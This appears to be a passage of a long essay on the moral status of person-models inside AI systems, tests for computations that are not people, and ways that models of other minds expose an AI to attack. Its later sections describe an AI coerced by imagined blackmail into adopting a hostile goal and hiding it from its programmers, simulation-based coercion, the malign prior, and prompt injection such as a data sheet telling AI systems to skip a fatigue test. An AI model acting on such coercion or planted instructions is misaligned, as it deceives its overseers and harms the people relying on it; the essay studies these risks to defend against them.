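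A commenter objected that a novelist has only one stream of experience. To imagine a character's grief, the novelist uses the same mental machinery that would otherwise produce the novelist's own feelings, so the grief belongs to the novelist. The commenter compared this to a robot that can run one mind at a time and carries ten others on drives in its backpack, and leaned toward counting one person instead of eleven. The essay responds with another thought experiment, in which someone with a vastly improved memory could work through a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a human by mental arithmetic and would feel nothing that the simulated human felt.

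The objection is convincing for human brains, which have little capacity to spare, but much less so for an AI that can run a thousand processes side by side. Bostrom and Shulman worry about this when they discuss digital actors. They would allow a contented digital mind to play a grieving character, as human actors do, but not by "method acting" that creates an inner character who suffers while the actor feels fine.

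The closest human counterpart to a genie's model of its operator is a shoulder advisor, an imagined version of a real person whom someone consults in their head. Someone who wonders what an old teacher would say about a plan usually imagines only a brief remark or expression. If that were enough to create a person, nearly everyone would be committing mindcrime every day. That conclusion could be true even though it is unwelcome, but imagining such a brief response probably involves too little computation to create a separate mind.

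### Characters played by language models

When a language model plays a character, the network that produces the text and the character in the text are separate candidates for moral status. In a 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang denied that the character has it. According to Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, he pointed out that a model can write a dialogue between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan without creating two conscious men. He considers the helpful chatbot just as fictional. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* replies that the usual candidate is whatever produces the text. That reply may preserve the network's candidacy, but it doesn't support Caesar's. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a similar view from Simon, who argues that any experience in a language model would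 belong to its hidden computation and not automatically to the character.

Shanahan doubts that the model plays a single character. Because it picks each word partly at random, he describes it as playing a set of characters that fit the conversation so far. A user can go back to an earlier point and get a different continuation. A human actor is a person with a body and needs apart from the role, but he describes these systems as "role play all the way down". He doesn't consider a text-only chatbot a candidate for consciousness, though he thinks a chatbot with a robot body or an avatar in a virtual world could become a candidate.

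The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the lasting companion a user seems to meet is an illusion, since ten replies in one conversation might come from ten data centers, connected only by the transcript. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, respond that the character exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each keep predicting what the other thinks. They conclude that it can persist even if different machines produce its replies.

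Keeling and Street apply Dennett's intentional stance and ask whose beliefs and desires best predict behavior. When two friends play Dungeons & Dragons as a queen and a bard, an observer can predict the queen's next move from what the queen wants. Predicting it from what her player wants works at least as well, and is simpler because it assumes only the two players' minds, without adding minds for the two characters. Keeling and Street see no unified mind behind a chatbot that corresponds to the player, so they take the character's own mind to be the best explanation. The weakest step is the claim that the network has no such unified mind. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether its models have sources of agency outside the assistant persona.

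Keeling and Street are neutral on whether characters are conscious, so their view does not by itself make a character a moral patient. The same is true of Chalmers's view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He describes the thing we talk to as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs, meaning that it behaves as if it had beliefs, whether or not it really does. He ties it to the conversation thread, not to the network or the hardware. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that this account largely leaves out experience, which matters most for mindcrime. If threads do have moral status, one network could host millions of moral patients at once.

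According to *The Language Trap*, Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's research on AI consciousness, gives current models about a 15% chance of being conscious, and Chalmers sees at least a one-in-four chance of conscious AI within a decade. Both estimates are for AI systems and don't cover the chance that a character, or a person the system is merely predicting, is conscious.

That last possibility is closest to the original mindcrime argument, and in a chat the person being predicted is usually the user. Keeling and Street cite Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found representations of emotions inside language models. These representations reflect the emotion relevant at a given point in the text. They do not by themselves follow one person over time, although the model may be able to track someone by looking back at earlier points. This is slight evidence that such models don't contain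 a lasting inner copy of the user.

### What a genie's designer can do

A designer does not need the right theory of consciousness if the approved models are so simple that no serious theory counts them as people. Base rates, tables, and sums like the one for the pouring time should qualify. So should a small formula with terms for beliefs and desires, such as the one that matched GPT-4o's guesses about fruit and containers. The designer should exclude step-by-step simulations of someone's thinking and large learned networks whose workings nobody understands.

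Suppose a designer thinks there is a 1% chance that the genie's detailed models are people. With 72 million runs a day, the expected number of victims is 720,000 a day. Because the models are all of the same kind, this average reflects a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 72 million a day. Halving the number of runs would halve the possible harm but leave the 1% chance unchanged. Switching to simple models would nearly eliminate that chance.

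Animal research already has rules for this kind of uncertainty. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the British system, in which every project on living vertebrates needs a license and its harms must be weighed against its benefits. Researchers must follow the "Three Rs": replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less suffering. A behaviorist genie applies the first rule to models of people, since it carries out tasks without using such models.

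The restriction doesn't address the problem of conscious subsystems, and if the genie is itself a large neural network, it doesn't settle whether that network is a moral patient. Keeling and Street think mutual prediction sustains a conversational character. If they are right, the restriction might make such a character less likely to form, because a genie with only a crude model of its operator could do little of that prediction.

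## Tests for computations that are certainly not people

A designer can inspect a genie's approved models of people one at a time, but can't inspect every program that a capable AI writes for itself. Those programs need an automatic check before they run. Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate would do this without defining a person, because it only has to identify some programs that certainly aren't people.

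### Soundness and coverage

Let *P* be the set of programs that run a person, either as a whole or in some part. A nonperson predicate *N* takes any program π and returns 0 or 1. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, 0 means "definitely not a person" and 1 means "don't know". The first requirement is soundness:

if N(π) = 0, then π is not in P

The test may return 1 for any number of harmless programs, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. A test that always returns 1 is sound because it never clears anything. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* gives a similar example: "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person". An AI limited to running what this test clears couldn't run any programs.

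The second requirement is coverage, meaning the test must clear enough programs for the AI to do its work. According to Arbital, an ambitious AI's work includes new AI designs, subsystems and good models of people. The alloy genie only has to simulate heat flow and crystal structure, estimate costs, and predict roughly how long a crew takes to pour.

In theory, designing a sound test requires only a partial understanding of consciousness. A designer who knows one feature that every person must have can classify any program that lacks it as not a person. Yudkowsky suspected that in practice nobody can resolve only part of their confusion about consciousness, and in 2008 he had no nonperson predicates except trivial ones.

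A plausible criterion can turn out to be unsound. *Computation Hazards*, a 2012 summary of discussions on LessWrong, at first called a program obviously safe if its output repeated after a short period. A commenter objected that a program can simulate a person and still have a short output. It could simulate the furnace operator for an hour and then print "yes". The summary's author agreed and changed the criterion to require that the program's whole behavior repeat.

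An AI can combine several tests. Yudkowsky would let any one of them clear a program, so that a quick test could handle most programs and slower tests would be needed only for models of people. This increases coverage, but the combination is sound only if every test is sound. A designer could instead require all the tests to clear a program. That combination is sound if at least one test is, but it may clear fewer programs.

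Suppose there are three independent tests, each of which clears 60% of the useful programs and has a 10% chance of being unsound. If a program needs to pass only one test, the AI can use 94% of the useful programs, but the combination has a 27% chance of being unsound. If a program must pass all three, the AI can use only 22%, and the chance of unsoundness is at most 0.1%. The stricter rule suits tests based on rival theories of consciousness, since the designer doesn't know which theory is right.

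### What Rice's theorem rules out

No test can correctly sort every program into those that run a person and those that don't. For example, a program might search for whole numbers that solve an equation and, if it finds them, run a detailed emulation of someone's brain. Assuming that the emulation is a person and the search is not, the program runs a person only if the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine, for every equation, whether such a solution exists, so no procedure can classify all such programs.

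This is a version of the argument behind Rice's theorem (1953). Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. Alfonseca and colleagues used the theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research center on existential risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers need to understand particular programs, not all possible ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Builders can also design an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

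A nonperson predicate avoids the theorem by returning "don't know". It can give that answer for every program that begins with an equation search and still be sound. Software engineers already use similar tests to prove that programs halt. These tests give a definite answer for some programs and leave the rest undecided.

The theorem applies only to the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that it doesn't cover traits that depend on how a program computes its answers. Some of those traits are easy to decide, such as the number of internal states a machine has. Personhood may well depend on how a program computes its answers, since Block's table of conversations could give the same replies as a person without any thought. A designer can therefore look for sound tests in the way programs are built.

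Clearing a whole class of programs at once is riskier, because the class may be Turing-complete, meaning that its members can carry out any computation that a computer can. In Yudkowsky's example, a simulation of gravity has enough bodies in the right starting positions that their movements work as the switches of a computer, and that computer could run a person. A test that cleared all simulations of gravity would clear this one too. The same may be true of simulations of molten metal, which an alloy designer would want to use.

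A designer can still show that a limited part of such a class contains no people, for instance a simulation of the sun and eight planets that starts from their measured positions and runs for a million steps. A commenter on *Computation Hazards* who had written game-playing programs similarly argued that Go is Turing-complete only if the board can grow without limit, and that any computer that fits on a standard board is trivial.

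### How reliable a test would have to be

If an AI considers a trillion models that are people, and its test wrongly clears one in a billion, it will clear a thousand people. At the same error rate, the foundry genie that ran 72 million detailed models of workers a day would wrongly clear about one person every two weeks, if all those models were people.

Trials couldn't establish that a test is this reliable. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a billion, a designer would have to run it on about three billion different programs known to be people, and it would have to reject every one. Nobody knows how to assemble such a collection, and making one might itself be mindcrime.

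An error rate can also mislead, because the test always returns the same result for the same program. If the AI finds one person-model that the test wrongly clears, it can run that model a trillion times. A designer therefore needs an argument that the test can't clear a person, not just a long record of success.

### How a test can fail

An AI that looks for the most accurate model will tend to find the test's mistakes. Suppose it has a million candidate models of a foundry worker, of which 1,000 are people, and the test rejects 999 of those. If the AI picked a cleared model at random, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the one person the test missed. But if the models that are people predict the worker best, it will pick that person every time.

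Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general problem that when designers block an AI's preferred option, the next best may be a very similar one that the block doesn't cover. Yudkowsky thought a model that passes the test might be an ordinary person-program in disguise, such as an approved "gravitational model" that encodes a human.

The disguise can arise without the AI intending it. Suppose the AI is allowed to choose the starting positions in a gravity simulator and searches for those that best predict the worker. With enough bodies and enough searching, it could end up with a set of positions that encodes him. The simulation of the planets avoids this because the designer fixed its starting positions.

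The test itself could also run a person. A commenter on Arbital's page, butnaru, pointed out that a test which runs a program and asks whether it feels conscious has already done the harm by the time it returns "don't know". A more sophisticated test might create a different person while analyzing the program, even if the program is harmless. For example, *Computation Hazards* suggests that the test might model a person for comparison.

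Using the test to check itself doesn't help, because that check might also run a person, and so might any check of the check. People can end this regress by verifying the first test by hand, if it is simple enough. Perhaps it would only read a program's code, count its operations and look for loops. Such a test would return "don't know" for many harmless programs.

### Whether the AI could work it out for itself

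A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay asked why designers had to devise a test for computations that are certainly not people if a friendly AI could do it for them. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Arbital calls this a development-order issue, because designers would need the test before they could safely ask an AI to devise it.

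Christiano doubted that this was a serious obstacle. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine the first AI that could predict his answers to questions of the form "Might X constitute mindcrime?" The AI would judge most of a useful computation to be free of mindcrime and flag every actual case as possible mindcrime, so it would be a nonperson predicate, at least by Yudkowsky's standards. Christiano found it implausible that this AI would do much moral harm, and asked whether its task was so much harder than answering other questions. Yudkowsky thought it was. He argued that an AI that learned to answer deep philosophical questions from examples might do so by simulating trillions of versions of him.

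Even without such an AI, Christiano thought, a primitive understanding of people would let an AI rule out the worst cases, and it could ask about doubtful ones. For example, an AI whose goal is whatever Yudkowsky would approve of after a thousand years of thought would soon realize that he would object to a literal simulation of those thousand years. The AI could also consider why it was running a program, since running one to predict what a person will do is a warning sign. Christiano wanted the AI to judge its thoughts with the same abilities it used to produce them, so that its judgment would keep up as it became more capable.

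Yudkowsky replied that any definition of a person that an early AI could use would have exceptions, and that a search for good models would tend to find those exceptions. He added that even with many recordings of him talking about consciousness, an AI might not know how to apply his words to computer programs. He asked Christiano which abilities the AI would develop, and in what order, to avoid committing a great deal of mindcrime.

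Christiano's suggestion about motives would help against disguised models, because the AI knows when it is using a model to predict the worker, however strange the model looks. It wouldn't help with a conscious memory allocator, which isn't used to predict anyone. Asking people about doubtful cases is practical only if such cases are rare. If the foundry genie were unsure about one in a million of its 72 million daily runs, people would have to answer 72 questions a day. If it were unsure about one in a thousand, they would have to answer 72,000. The AI could group similar cases, but it would have to know which differences matter.

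### Candidate criteria

Researchers have suggested features that something might need to be a person. A test could classify programs that lack one of these features as not people, but it would be sound only if the theory behind it is right.

| What the test clears | When it is sound | Useful work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Very small computations | If a mind needs a lot of computation | Sums, short formulas and small tables |
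| Single lookups in a table | If a mind depends on processing, not just on correct responses | Predictions for situations already on record |
| Programs without recurrence | If recurrent processing theory is right | Large networks that run once per prediction |
| Systems with near-zero integrated information | If integrated information theory is right, and only approximately | Almost anything on an ordinary computer |
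| Systems with no listed indicators | If every conscious system must have at least one | Much simple software |

A limit on size is easy to check, but it has to cover running time and memory as well as program length. A program of a few lines can run every possible program in turn, and with enough time and memory it would eventually run a person. The limit must also apply to the total when programs pass results to one another, or an AI could split a person into millions of small computations.

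With a limit of a million operations per prediction, the genie could add up 30 effects on a worker's pouring time thousands of times. Rough estimates put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the limit allows as much computation as a brain does in a billionth of a second. Such a low limit fits Bostrom and Shulman's view that significant consciousness needs significant computation.

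However, nobody knows how small a program must be to not matter morally. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) takes the view that consciousness comes in degrees, so even simple programs that learn from rewards may matter a tiny bit. On this view, no size limit guarantees that a program doesn't matter at all, but a low limit would keep the harm from each run very small.

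**Lookup tables.** Most functionalists could accept a test that classifies lookup tables as not people, because finding an entry involves almost no processing. A strict behaviorist, who thinks that having a mind is just responding in the right ways, could not accept it. The test would also have to check the program that compiles the table, because that program may simulate people.

The program must also stop after looking up one entry. A program that looks up entries repeatedly and stores each result can run any computation, because a computer can itself be described as a table of rules used in this way. Each added yes-or-no fact also doubles the size of the table. A table for the 30 facts about a worker would fit on a phone, but one for 60 facts would need about a billion times as many entries.

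**No recurrence.** According to recurrent processing theory, we see something consciously only when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones. On this theory, a network that passes its input forward once and returns a pouring time isn't conscious, no matter how large it is. So some networks could pass this test even if they were too large to pass a size limit. A language model writing a reply would fail because each word it produces becomes part of its input.

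Other theories give less support to this criterion. Higher-order theories, which tie consciousness to a system's representations of its own mental states, don't clearly require feedback. Integrated information theory requires feedback in the hardware, so it doesn't rule out consciousness when a program without loops runs on a computer that has them. Functionalists also have reason to doubt the criterion, because a programmer can replace a loop that runs a thousand times with a thousand separate stages that do the same calculations in the same order. If the first version is a person, it is hard to see why the second wouldn't be.

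The criterion also does not clear ordinary simulations of heat flow as non-people, because they calculate each moment from the one before. The alloy genie would need another way to clear them.

One test would clear any system whose integrated information is near zero. Integrated information theory assigns some consciousness to any system with a value above zero, so the test could still clear slightly conscious systems. Since the value depends on the hardware, the test could clear every program on an ordinary computer, from the genie's heat-flow simulations to a complete brain emulation. If functionalism is right instead, the test offers almost no protection.

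Designers could apply the measure to a program's structure, but the theory doesn't justify this, and the calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of elements grows. It involves comparing ways to divide a system into parts. There are about 537 million ways to divide 30 elements into two groups, and about 10⁹⁰ ways to divide 300.

**Indicators of consciousness.** In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues listed 14 properties that would make an AI more likely to be conscious. They drew the list from several scientific theories, including recurrent processing theory, higher-order theories, and global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is made available throughout the mind. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), they found no AI with more than a few of these properties but thought engineers could build systems with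 most of them using existing techniques.

*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) points out that the 2023 list assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues published a more formal version of the method in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they argue there that the method can also accommodate theories that don't make this assumption.

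Both versions are more useful for identifying programs that deserve concern than for ruling out consciousness. A program with many indicators is more likely to be conscious, but one with none might still be conscious in a way that no theory on the list describes. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* mentions continual learners and distributed swarms as systems that current lists might misjudge. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) predicts that assessments of AI consciousness will give only probabilities for the foreseeable future.

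*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) shows how such a probability might be calculated. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators. The model works out what these estimates imply under rival views of consciousness and averages the results, giving more weight to views that seem more credible. An average like this can hardly ever rule out consciousness completely. If a view with 1% of the weight gives a program a 10% chance of being conscious, the overall chance is at least 0.1%.

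*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) suggests a narrower check, looking for states that would feel good or bad if the AI were conscious. If only beings with such feelings are moral patients, a program without these states is safe to run even if it is conscious. The check might clear a memory allocator, which a limit on modeling people wouldn't cover. It would be less useful for detailed models of workers, because predicting a frightened worker may require something that functions like fear. The check is also unsound if the death of a conscious being matters even when it can't suffer.

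The sum of 30 effects on pouring time is small, has no recurrence and probably has none of the indicators. A designer could require the genie's human models to meet all three criteria. The combined test would then be sound if any one of the criteria was. An AI that had to predict people as accurately as possible might find few useful models that passed. A behaviorist genie needs only crude models, so the strict test would hardly restrict it. Its physical simulations would fail on size and recurrence, so its builders would have to clear the simulations separately, with fixed starting conditions and a fixed number of steps.

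## Models of other minds as a way in for attackers

A model of a mind can be dangerous to run even if the model certainly isn't a person. Suppose the foundry genie predicts that a burglar will come on Sunday, when the guard is off, and moves the nickel to a locked room. The burglar has changed what the genie does without sending it a message, because the genie has a model of him. This influence is harmless, since he would rather the genie hadn't thought of him. The danger comes from minds that can foresee how others will model them and choose their behavior to influence those models.

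### Blackmail and breakout

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists several ways this could go wrong, apart from moral harm to any civilization that the AI models. One is blackmail by a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. The genie derives the threat itself, without being sent one, by working out what such an AI would do. It concludes that something terrible will happen unless it adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers.

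Blackmail makes sense only if the genie is likely enough to give in. Let *c* be what the blackmailer loses by carrying out the threat, *G* its gain if the genie gives in, and *p* the chance that the genie does. The threat is worth making on average if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*c*. It is never worth making against an AI that is certain to refuse. But if the gain is a billion times the loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of giving in is about enough. A genie that models blackmailers therefore needs an almost perfectly reliable policy of refusal, which a genie that can't model them doesn't need.

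Another danger is that predicting a hostile superintelligence in enough detail may amount to running one. Suppose the genie models an advanced alien engineer to find out how it would strengthen an alloy. If the model is detailed enough, the simulated engineer might reason that the genie will act on its answer, and return a design that serves its own goals. Yudkowsky held that we should avoid having hostile superintelligences anywhere near us, including simulated ones.

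Christiano found this "really unconcerning". He thought it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a far better route to powerful AI than people's own research. He also expected any AI with that much computing power to reason about its own thinking, so its designers would have to make sure it judged its own robustness correctly, which they need to do anyway. Yudkowsky replied that he was worried specifically about genies. A genie may have great cognitive power but use only a fraction of it, because its preferences are limited. A hostile agent inside it could be smaller than the genie and still be dangerous, because that agent's preferences would not be limited.

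In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant raised a milder version of this worry about models of people. Predicting what a goal-directed reasoner will do can turn into a search through possible programs, some of which are goal-directed reasoners themselves. They judged that modeling people makes such unexpected agents only slightly more likely.

### Control of the AI's beliefs about where it is

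A distant mind could also exploit an AI's uncertainty about its own location. The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a human version. Dr. Evil, safe in a fortress on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth. His opponents, who never lie, tell him that they have made a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, in a replica of the fortress. They say they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

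In the argument for equal credence, researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, since the researchers make the duplicate however the coin lands.

The disputed step is that Al's confidence that the coin landed heads should also stay at 10% if he learns that either it landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga supports this with a variant in which the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because someone would have woken up feeling exactly the same either way. "Heads and Al" is then one ninth as likely as "tails and Al", and also one ninth as likely as "tails and duplicate". The two tails cases must therefore be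 equally likely, so Al should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or himself.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a similar attack on an AI. Suppose the genie's goal is to serve whoever causes its inputs, and its designers expect that to be the operator at the keyboard.

1. A distant superintelligence runs *N* copies of the genie and gives them the same inputs as the real one.
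2. The genie works out that these copies exist and can't tell whether it is one of them.
3. It counts all *N* + 1 candidates equally, so its credence in being the real one is 1/(*N* + 1). With a million copies, that is about one in a million.
4. The simulator causes every copy's inputs, so the genie concludes that it almost certainly works for the simulator and does what the simulator wants.
5. The real genie reasons just as the copies do, so it also serves the simulator, but on Earth.

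The real genie learns of the copies only by modeling the superintelligence, which runs them because it expects an accurate model of it to include them. Running the copies takes few resources, and the superintelligence could gain everything the real genie might go on to control. Making the genie expect copies that don't exist would take even fewer resources.

Whether that trick works depends on how the genie assigns probability to being a copy. Elga's rule applies only among individuals in the same possible world, so it doesn't require anyone to believe they are a brain in a vat merely because they might be. An AI that keeps to this rule can be no more confident that it is a copy than that the copies exist. An AI that also favors possible worlds in proportion to how many copies they contain is much easier to persuade that it is a copy. The table shows the result for a million copies.

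| Initial credence that the copies exist | Credence in being a copy, by Elga's rule alone | Credence in being a copy, if worlds with more copies count for more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.99% |
| One in a million | One in a million | 50% |

Yudkowsky listed three conditions under which he would expect the attack to succeed by default:

- The AI reasons about what causes its inputs and treats itself as part of the world it reasons about.
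- It believes that distant superintelligences probably care what happens in our part of the universe and use a logical decision theory. An agent with such a theory chooses as if its choice also settled what accurate models of it predict.
- A change in its beliefs about its environment can redirect its preferences.

A behaviorist genie never forms the beliefs about distant superintelligences that the attack requires. Designers could also avoid giving an AI goals that depend on who causes its inputs, or add a check that responds directly to a physical switch, whatever the AI believes about its surroundings.

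Elga was uncomfortable with what his rule implied. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in his fortress, each sharing his experiences and facing torture if it surrendered. His opponents could respond with thousands, and he with millions. An AI's programmers could likewise run copies that really do serve the operator, but they would lose this race to a civilization with more computers.

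### Whether the AI could learn better

Christiano regarded counting all observers equally as a critical learning failure. An AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation would keep making wrong predictions, and he hoped it would have learned from them by the hundredth. If it was less sure, it would make only a few errors, which people could correct. He warned that even a few could be dangerous, because they might occur in all of the AI's prediction systems at once and persist until someone intervened.

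How much the AI learns from uneventful days depends on when it expects the simulator to intervene. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it is a copy and thinks a simulator would visibly intervene on 10% of days. After 100 uneventful days, its credence in being a copy falls to about 3%. But if it expects the simulator to wait for one decisive moment, uneventful days before then are equally likely inside and outside a simulation, so its credence stays at 99.9%.

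Yudkowsky answered that the belief might be true. If the AI gives in only when the copies exist, a distant superintelligence has a reason to create them. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argued that Elga's equal-count rule treats plain uncertainty as if it were a risk with known odds. He also showed that the rule gives strange results with infinitely many copies. In his example, Morgan has infinitely many duplicates, and each lives through infinitely many periods that feel the same. An invisible number on her left leg identifies the duplicate, and one on her right leg identifies the period. Whatever the left number is, only finitely many right numbers are as small, so under the rule she should be certain that the right number is larger. But by the same reasoning, whatever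 the right number is, she should be certain that the left number is at least as large. Weatherson took this as good evidence against the rule, though not as a refutation. An AI that gives up the rule still needs another way to decide how likely it is to be a copy.

### The malign prior

Christiano also argued that hostile minds could influence a predictor even if nobody set it up to model them. His argument concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, an idealized method of prediction. It predicts the next item in a sequence using every computer program that would have produced the items so far. A program of *L* bits gets a weight of 2^−*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight. Christiano called this prior malign because hostile agents might control some of its predictions.

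*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains how. Suppose the method has to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and reads off the typing. Another simulates a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and broadcast the same typing. If the second program is short enough, it gets a substantial share of the weight. The inhabitants can predict correctly for years, then predict falsely when someone is about to make an important decision. Their plan doesn't make the program any longer, because the program contains only the laws and starting state of their universe, and the inhabitants come up with the plan themselves.

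Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules, a starting pattern and a way to read the output might take 16 bytes, while the observations behind an important decision would take at least a million bytes. The inhabitants can also ignore cases they don't care about. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these guesses give the inhabitants an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. The size of the starting pattern is the most doubtful figure, since nobody has shown that an 8-by-8 block of cells can give rise to intelligent life.

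This kind of attack might fail for several reasons. The universal prior is hard to compute, so real systems may never use it. A version that penalized slow programs would give less weight to those that simulate whole universes, though fast programs might be hostile too. Civilizations with different aims might cancel out one another's influence, unless the simplest one dominates or they share the influence, for example by each acting 1% of the time. Programmers could also choose their version of the prior based on a precise historical detail, which attackers would need a lot of computation to predict.

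A review posted with Xu's essay argues that the problem extends beyond the universal prior and would threaten any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, can reason about which civilizations probably exist, and forms its hypotheses directly about its own observations. Such an AI has to explain why it sees the world from one particular machine, and the hypothesis that someone is simulating that machine's point of view explains this very well.

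Wyeth (2025) partly accepts this in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth used to think that if the universal prior gives significant weight to simulators, people should too, so there is no attack. But the prior doesn't account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and attackers could exploit this mistake. They would still face many obstacles. Their universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and provide vast computing power. They would also have to care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

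Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. In the example, people are deciding whether to go to war with an alien civilization or accept its unfair demands. They ask an honest oracle which choice their president will approve of ten years later. The oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation whose makers favor the aliens. It expects them to show it an approving president if it advises giving in, so it gives that advice.

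Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by how much the decision matters if that possibility is true. If there are a million copies, but the real decision matters a billion times as much as any copy's, the real case gets 99.9% of the weight, so the AI should act as if it were real, whatever it believes about being a copy. This works for an alloy designer that receives its task as numbers, but a genie that serves whoever causes its inputs can't weigh the stakes until it has decided whom it serves.

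Current models could use a similar rule when they suspect that their targets are simulated. Mythos 5 suspected this in its hacking tests. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which cheema quotes, says it is prudent for a model that suspects it is being tested to behave as if the consequences may be real.

The malign prior matters to a genie's designer because banning the genie from thinking about aliens might not be enough. If the genie searches freely through programs for the best predictor of furnace temperatures, the candidates could include a program that contains a civilization. A genie that only fits a few constants in known heat-flow equations does not search over such programs.

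### Threats against the values an AI holds

Rivals on Earth could make threats too, and they can send messages. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that if an AI accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them, those values become a target. Another AI that wants the foundry's nickel could threaten to poison the city's water, and an AI that cared about the residents might hand over the nickel. A genie that cares only about the strength of its test bars would have no reason to give in, because the worst a rival could threaten to do to it is spoil some bars.

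The operator does care about the residents, so the rival could threaten her instead. The restriction still leaves someone to threaten, but a person decides how to respond and can call the police or ask for help.

### An AI that can't imagine a deceiver

Ignorance of minds also creates a security risk, because an AI that can't represent a deceiver may obey any instruction it reads. Suppose the alloy genie reads suppliers' data sheets, and one of them tells AI systems to skip the fatigue test. A human clerk would wonder who wrote the instruction and what they stood to gain, but the genie can consider only the text itself.

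For decades, people have fooled programs that have no model of human minds. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to the directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

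Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user and couldn't keep the two apart. His solution was capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and he has none for the billing file, so the attack fails even if no one suspects him. Blocking particular file names wouldn't have solved the problem, since the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control and gave the first formal definition of a program being free of such attacks.

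Language models have a worse form of the same weakness. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that the model reads, such as a hidden line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI to approve the candidate. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep instructions separate from data. A language model lacks this separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

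Language models know a great deal about people, and their record shows that such knowledge gives an AI some protection against attackers. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that smarter models are less likely to obey crude commands planted in web pages. Attackers have responded with social engineering, deceiving the AI as a con artist would deceive an employee. One fake email about a company restructuring worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests. OpenAI compares spotting such messages to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

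Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

A behaviorist genie would be unmoved by a con artist's appeals to urgency or friendship, but it might obey a crude command that a current model would recognize as an attack. That may be a good tradeoff, because crude commands are easier to block from outside the AI than such appeals.

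### Permissions in place of suspicion

One simple way to block such attacks is to limit the AI to a person's privileges while it reads that person's text. David C recommends this rule, which came from a discussion between two programmers. For example, a supplier may state an alloy's strength but may not change the foundry's tests. So while the genie reads the supplier's data sheet, it could only copy numbers into a table, and the sentence about the fatigue test would have no effect.

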